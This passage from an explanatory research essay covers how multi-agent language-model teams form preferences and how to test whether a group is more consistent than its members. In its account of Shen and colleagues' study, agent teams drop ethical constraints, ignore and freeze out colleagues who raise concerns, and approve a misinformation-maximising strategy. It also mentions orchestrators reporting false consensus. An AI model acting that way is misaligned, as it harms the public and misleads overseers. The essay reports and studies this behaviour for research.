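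With the version that left the decision to the users, GPT recommended an option in only one of the 1,200 cases, and Claude and Qwen never did. Instead, the models nearly always explained which option each approach would favour and asked the users which approach they wanted. When both users had the same favourite, GPT recommended it every time, Claude 98.5% of the time and Qwen 82.8% of the time, so the models were not reluctant to make recommendations in general. A hospital that wants to keep this kind of influence for itself can therefore largely do so by adding a sentence to the prompt, as long as someone is available to answer the question.

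### Teams with different priorities from their members

A team whose orchestrator and workers all run on the same model may not express the preferences that the model expresses when it acts alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. Their main experiments compared a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 with a team of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

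Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and a communications director wrote the final proposal. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, the consultancy had to propose how a regional bank could increase its profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false articles tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

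A language model graded the proposals on their business value and on how well they followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The software tasks needed no grader because views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis could be measured directly. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

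| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. In the consultancy, single agents refused the task more often, and refusals earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, about 78% of the ethics gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

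Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and propose two causes. The first is task decomposition. An agent with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but an agent that only had to search the web or project revenues just did that task. Constraints tended to disappear when the manager left them out of a subtask. On the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams mostly used a language model without such safeguards.

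The second cause is that agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. Agents that refused to take part also stopped receiving emails. The communications director therefore heard mainly from agents that had no objections. In one run of the news task, a programmer proposed a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible, and a colleague who had written a more balanced algorithm approved the strategy without comment.

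This is a realistic version of the hospital's missing outage report. The last agent in the chain may have the same values as a single agent, but it works from material that other agents have already filtered. This explanation is based on reading transcripts, so it is less certain than the gap itself. The gap varied little across 90 ways of organising the consultancy, with different sizes, roles and lines of communication.

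The study measured alignment, meaning adherence to the developer's specification, not transitivity. A team that always put profit ahead of ethics could have perfectly consistent preferences. However, the results are evidence against the idea that a team has the same priorities as the model it runs on.

How much they challenge it depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. It stayed the same size on the news task, because the upgrade made single agents and teams equally more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. A hospital that knows how a model trades off cost and safety when working alone would still have to test how the same model does so in a team.

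## How could one test whether a group is more consistent than its members?

Nobody appears to have fitted a utility function to the choices of a multi-agent system and compared it with those of its members. The closest experiments measure something else. Keshmirian and colleagues compared groups with single models, but asked them to rate one act at a time, and such ratings can't form a preference cycle. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) scores "collective rationality", but uses the term for cooperation between copies of a model in games and for the accuracy of groups.

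A researcher could build the direct test from methods that already exist for single models. The hard part is making the comparison fair.

### The basic comparison

The hospital's three plans make only one triad, which isn't enough to estimate a cycle rate. Suppose the hospital instead has 84 decisions, from payroll software to ambulance routes, with ten candidate plans for each. The researcher writes a fixed description of every plan. Each decision has 45 pairs of plans. Each agent judges every pair alone, and the agents also judge it together by vote, by debate and as an orchestrated team.

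The group and its individual members should be asked the same question and should answer in the same format. *Do llms have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models' ratings of tasks changed when they replied in free text rather than in a structured format. If the single agents answered with a letter and the orchestrator wrote a report, the format alone could produce a difference between them.

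The researcher then compares the systems on three measures:

- **Triad cycle rate.** This is the most direct measure, but it ignores how strongly a system favours each option.
- **Violations of strong stochastic transitivity.** This takes the strength of preferences into account, but measuring it requires repeated answers to every pair.
- **Fit of a utility function on held-out pairs.** The researcher should hold back whole pairs, not just some of the answers to each pair.

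Single models already do well on the last measure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. A group has little room to improve on that, so the plans should be hard to tell apart on this measure.

### What could make the comparison misleading

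A fair test compares the group with one model sampled as many times as the group makes calls. For example, a debate among three agents over three rounds uses nine model calls per pair. Suppose one agent has a cycle rate of 16% and the debate has a rate of 5%. If the agent's errors are independent, a majority of nine replies from that agent alone would have a rate of 1.9%, lower than the debate's. In a mixed group, each member needs its own control of this kind.

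The researcher should show every pair of options in both orders, because position bias can create or hide cycles. Debate can change this bias, so testing only the members isn't enough. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), the position-bias score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge changed from 0.772 to 0.696 after one round of debate with a copy of itself.

The researcher should run the debates both with a fixed first speaker and with a random one, since that choice alone can move the cycle rate between zero and 25%. With only one version, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of debate from the effect of speaking order.

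Testing each pair of options in a fresh session prevents a system from using its earlier answers. An agent that remembers choosing build over buy and buy over patch can choose build over patch just to be consistent. Its choices then form no cycles, but the ranking may depend on which pairs came first. *Why subagents* describes this problem more generally, showing that a system with hidden internal state that responds to its own choices can have path-dependent preferences.

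The version with memory therefore needs several runs with the pairs in different sequences. Pokharel and colleagues compare runs with *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A system that picked a random ranking at the start of each run and followed it would never produce a cycle, but its average τ would be zero. In Pokharel and colleagues' tests on homelessness services and emergency-room triage, Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs.

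If a group refuses to answer 10% of pairs at random, only 73% (0.9³) of its triads will have all three comparisons. Real refusals probably fall on the closest choices, where cycles are most likely, so dropping them would make the group look more consistent than it is. The researcher needs to decide how to handle refusals before the test starts. One option is to count a refusal, or an answer that changes with presentation order, as a tie. The researcher would then report the number of ties for each system and compare cycle rates only on triads that every system completed.

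An orchestrator can also hide a tie among its workers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to recognise when stated preferences don't settle a question, and warns that a model can then report a consensus that doesn't exist in the data. The researcher should keep the workers' own answers to check for this.

### How many triads are enough?

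The number of triads depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. To compare two cycle rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of independent triads per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 triads. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700 triads, while distinguishing 9.3% from 16%, the rates for three noisy voters and for one, takes only about 380. The smaller sample needed at these higher rates is another reason to use closely matched plans.

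The test needs more than one set of 25 options. Although one set contains 2,300 triads, they are built from only 300 pairs, so an error on a single pair can create up to 23 cycles.

The size of this effect depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a system has one ranking and goes against it with the same small probability on every pair. The cycle rate from 25 options then has nearly 12 times the variance it would have with 2,300 independent triads. To match the precision of independent triads, the researcher would need 12 separate sets of 25 options, or 3,600 pairs per condition. With ten options per set, the same calculation gives 84 sets and 3,780 pairs, which is why the hospital example uses 84 decisions. Triads with no options in common would take about 6,900 pairs, so sharing pairs still cuts the number of questions by nearly half.

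Real choices won't match this model exactly. Errors mostly affect options that are close in rank, which reduces the overlap. But cycles also cluster in particular sets, as they did in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, which makes the estimate less certain. A *bootstrap* accounts for both. The researcher draws 84 decisions at random from the original 84, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the group and its members. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. Both conditions should use the same draw, so a hard decision counts equally for both. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap with 1,000 draws to compare the coherence of models' preferences, although it draws individual items rather than whole sets.

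Asking about a random selection of pairs wouldn't save much. Pokharel and colleagues point out that if a researcher asks about each pair with probability p, only a fraction p³ of the triads will be complete. Asking about half the pairs would complete an eighth of the triads.

The full test is feasible, though debating 3,780 pairs in both presentation orders, with nine calls per debate, takes about 68,000 calls. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used 102,960 calls to compare every pair of 144 scenarios ten times. Measuring strong stochastic transitivity would require repeating the debates ten times, which takes about 680,000 calls, so a researcher might do that for only some of the decisions.

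### Measuring whose ranking it is

The same data can show how much each member influences the group. The researcher first fits a utility function uᵢ to each agent's choices when it works alone. A regression then finds the weights wᵢ that best predict the group's choices:

P(x ≻ y) = σ(Σ wᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. An agent with a weight of zero has no influence, and one with a negative weight pushes the group away from the options that agent prefers.

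Suppose the group has two agents. Agent 1's utilities are 2 for build, 1 for buy and 0 for patch. Agent 2's are 0 for build, 2 for buy and 1 for patch. The group chooses build over buy 62% of the time and buy over patch 88% of the time. Reversing σ turns these percentages into 0.5 and 2, which gives two equations:

- Build against buy: w₁ − 2w₂ = 0.5
- Buy against patch: w₁ + w₂ = 2

The solution is w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5, so Agent 1 has three times as much influence as Agent 2. The remaining pair, build and patch, can be used to check the model. The weights predict that the group chooses build over patch with probability σ(2 × 1.5 − 0.5), or 92%. If the observed rate is very different, the model doesn't describe this group.

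The weights are comparable only if the utilities have the same spread, as they do here. Doubling all of Agent 1's utilities would halve its weight without changing its influence.

A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, cited in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), gives some theoretical support for adding weighted utilities. If a group's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem assumes that the group's preferences are coherent, which is what the test is meant to check for a group of language models.

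The regression also can't represent a cycle, because the weighted sum gives each option a single number. If three agents have Condorcet's rankings, with utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and vote on every pair, the regression's best prediction is 50% for each pair, but the group chooses build over buy every time. The regression fits badly even though the three agents have equal influence, so the researcher should report its fit alongside the weights.

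### When the agents are copies

If both agents have Agent 1's utilities, w₁ and w₂ multiply the same number, and only their sum affects the prediction. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 then fit exactly as well as 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, so no amount of data can show whether the agents share the decision or one of them makes it alone. This problem will be common because most debate systems use copies of one model.

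The solution is to give the copies different rankings that the researcher knows in advance. *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to measure negotiating strength. The participants, who could be people or AI agents, have to agree on one option, and each earns a different known reward from it. The team's utility for an option is the sum of the members' rewards, weighted by each member's negotiating strength. The table shows one of the paper's examples, with four members and five options.

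| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member with strength 1.6 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Member with strength 1.2 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Member with strength 0.8 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Member with strength 0.4 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| Total reward | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that the team chooses it | 6% | 20% | 44% | 13% | 16% |

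Because the total reward is the same for every option, a team of equally strong members would choose each option 20% of the time. Any lasting departure from 20% is evidence of unequal influence. The strongest member earns most from option 3, which the team chooses more than twice as often.

With language models, the researcher should also rotate the rankings, so that each agent argues for each ranking equally often. Otherwise an agent could seem influential because its ranking was easy to defend.

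Agents may not keep to the rankings they are assigned. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) cites research in which agents silently adopted the majority's answer, and suggests that training makes it hard for models to maintain a partisan position. An agent that quickly gives up an assigned ranking might defend its own preferences for longer. The researcher should at least check that each agent follows its assigned ranking when it works alone.

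Preferences can change when agents interact, so even that check may not be enough. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated three models' preferences from standard questionnaires and again from strategic games. In the games, the models gave less weight to the environment and more to their own payoff. Gemini's verdicts on moral dilemmas also shifted as soon as it was in a debate, before it had read its partner's answer. Recording each agent's opening answer in the debate would help separate this kind of shift from the influence of the other agents.

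### What a consistent group might be

If the debate has a much lower cycle rate than any of its members, the regression weights can suggest why. If one agent has nearly all the weight, the group may be returning that agent's settled ranking. If every weight is near zero, the group may be following a rule unrelated to its members' preferences, such as alphabetical order, which renaming the plans would expose. If several agents have substantial weights and the regression predicts held-out pairs well, the group's ranking looks like a compromise.

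Even a compromise doesn't show that the group is a unified agent, because any complete and transitive set of choices can be described by a utility function, whatever produced it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating tests of this kind as diagnostics of a trained system, since the results vary with the prompt, the model and the subject. The seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* had coherent rankings by the usual measures, but the outcomes they ranked highly did not work as incentives for them. A group could also rank plans consistently without acting to bring about the ones it prefers.

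*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that pooling the choices of Condorcet's three voters violates even weak stochastic transitivity, so a group's violation doesn't show that any of its members is inconsistent.

### A stricter, causal test

Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond propose a more demanding criterion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. A group counts as a collective agent if one can treat it as a single agent with a single goal and correctly predict its behaviour, including after someone changes its members' preferences or circumstances. In simplified notation, the requirement is

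P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V\* after change ω(y))

V is what the members do, and τ translates it into a choice by the group. V\* is the choice in the single-agent model, and ω translates a change to the members into a change to that model. For example, if the hospital tells one worker to care twice as much about outages, ω must give the resulting shift in the group's utilities, and the new utilities must predict the group's new choices.

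In this definition, an agent responds rationally to some utility function in every situation, for instance by choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. That condition alone is too weak, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. A *non-trivial* agent must also change its way of choosing in some circumstances. A system that always picks the alphabetically first plan has transitive preferences but fails the second condition.

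The criterion also allows a group to have a goal that none of its members has. In *actor-critic* learning, a common way to train AI systems, an actor picks the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic's goal is to predict rewards accurately. Neither has the goal of maximising the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the pair behaves exactly like one agent that does.

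The researchers also applied the criterion to voting, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens voted on how much to pollute. The researchers made citizens less keen on pollution by varying amounts, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into a utility function for each country. They then tested how well these functions predicted pollution after 500 new changes.

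| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when ignoring the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Lets a random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Countries that maximised total utility or took the median vote behaved much like single agents. Countries with a random decider did not, even though each decider had a perfectly consistent utility function. A cycle rate calculated separately for each decider would not have shown this.

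The simulation is a favourable case for median voting because, given what the other countries do, the citizens' preferences are single-peaked, so Condorcet's cycle can't arise. The citizens are equations rather than language models, and Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language models only as a possible application.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* uses information theory to test whether language-model agents act as a coordinated group or just a collection of individuals. The agents played a guessing game without communicating directly, and their guesses complemented one another more when each agent had a persona and was told to think about what the others might do. This is evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show what the group prefers or whether its preferences are transitive.

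A group could pass the causal test even if the same rational agent made every decision, because the single-agent model could use that agent's utility function. The hospital would therefore still need the influence regression to tell whose preferences the group has.

The experiment with assigned rankings could be a small version of the causal test, because the researcher can change the rankings and predict the effect. In the two-agent example, Agent 1 has a weight of 1.5 and Agent 2 a weight of 0.5. If they swap rankings, the group's rate of choosing build over buy should fall from 62% to 8%. If it stays at 62%, the weights depended on the rankings rather than the agents, perhaps because one ranking was easier to argue for.
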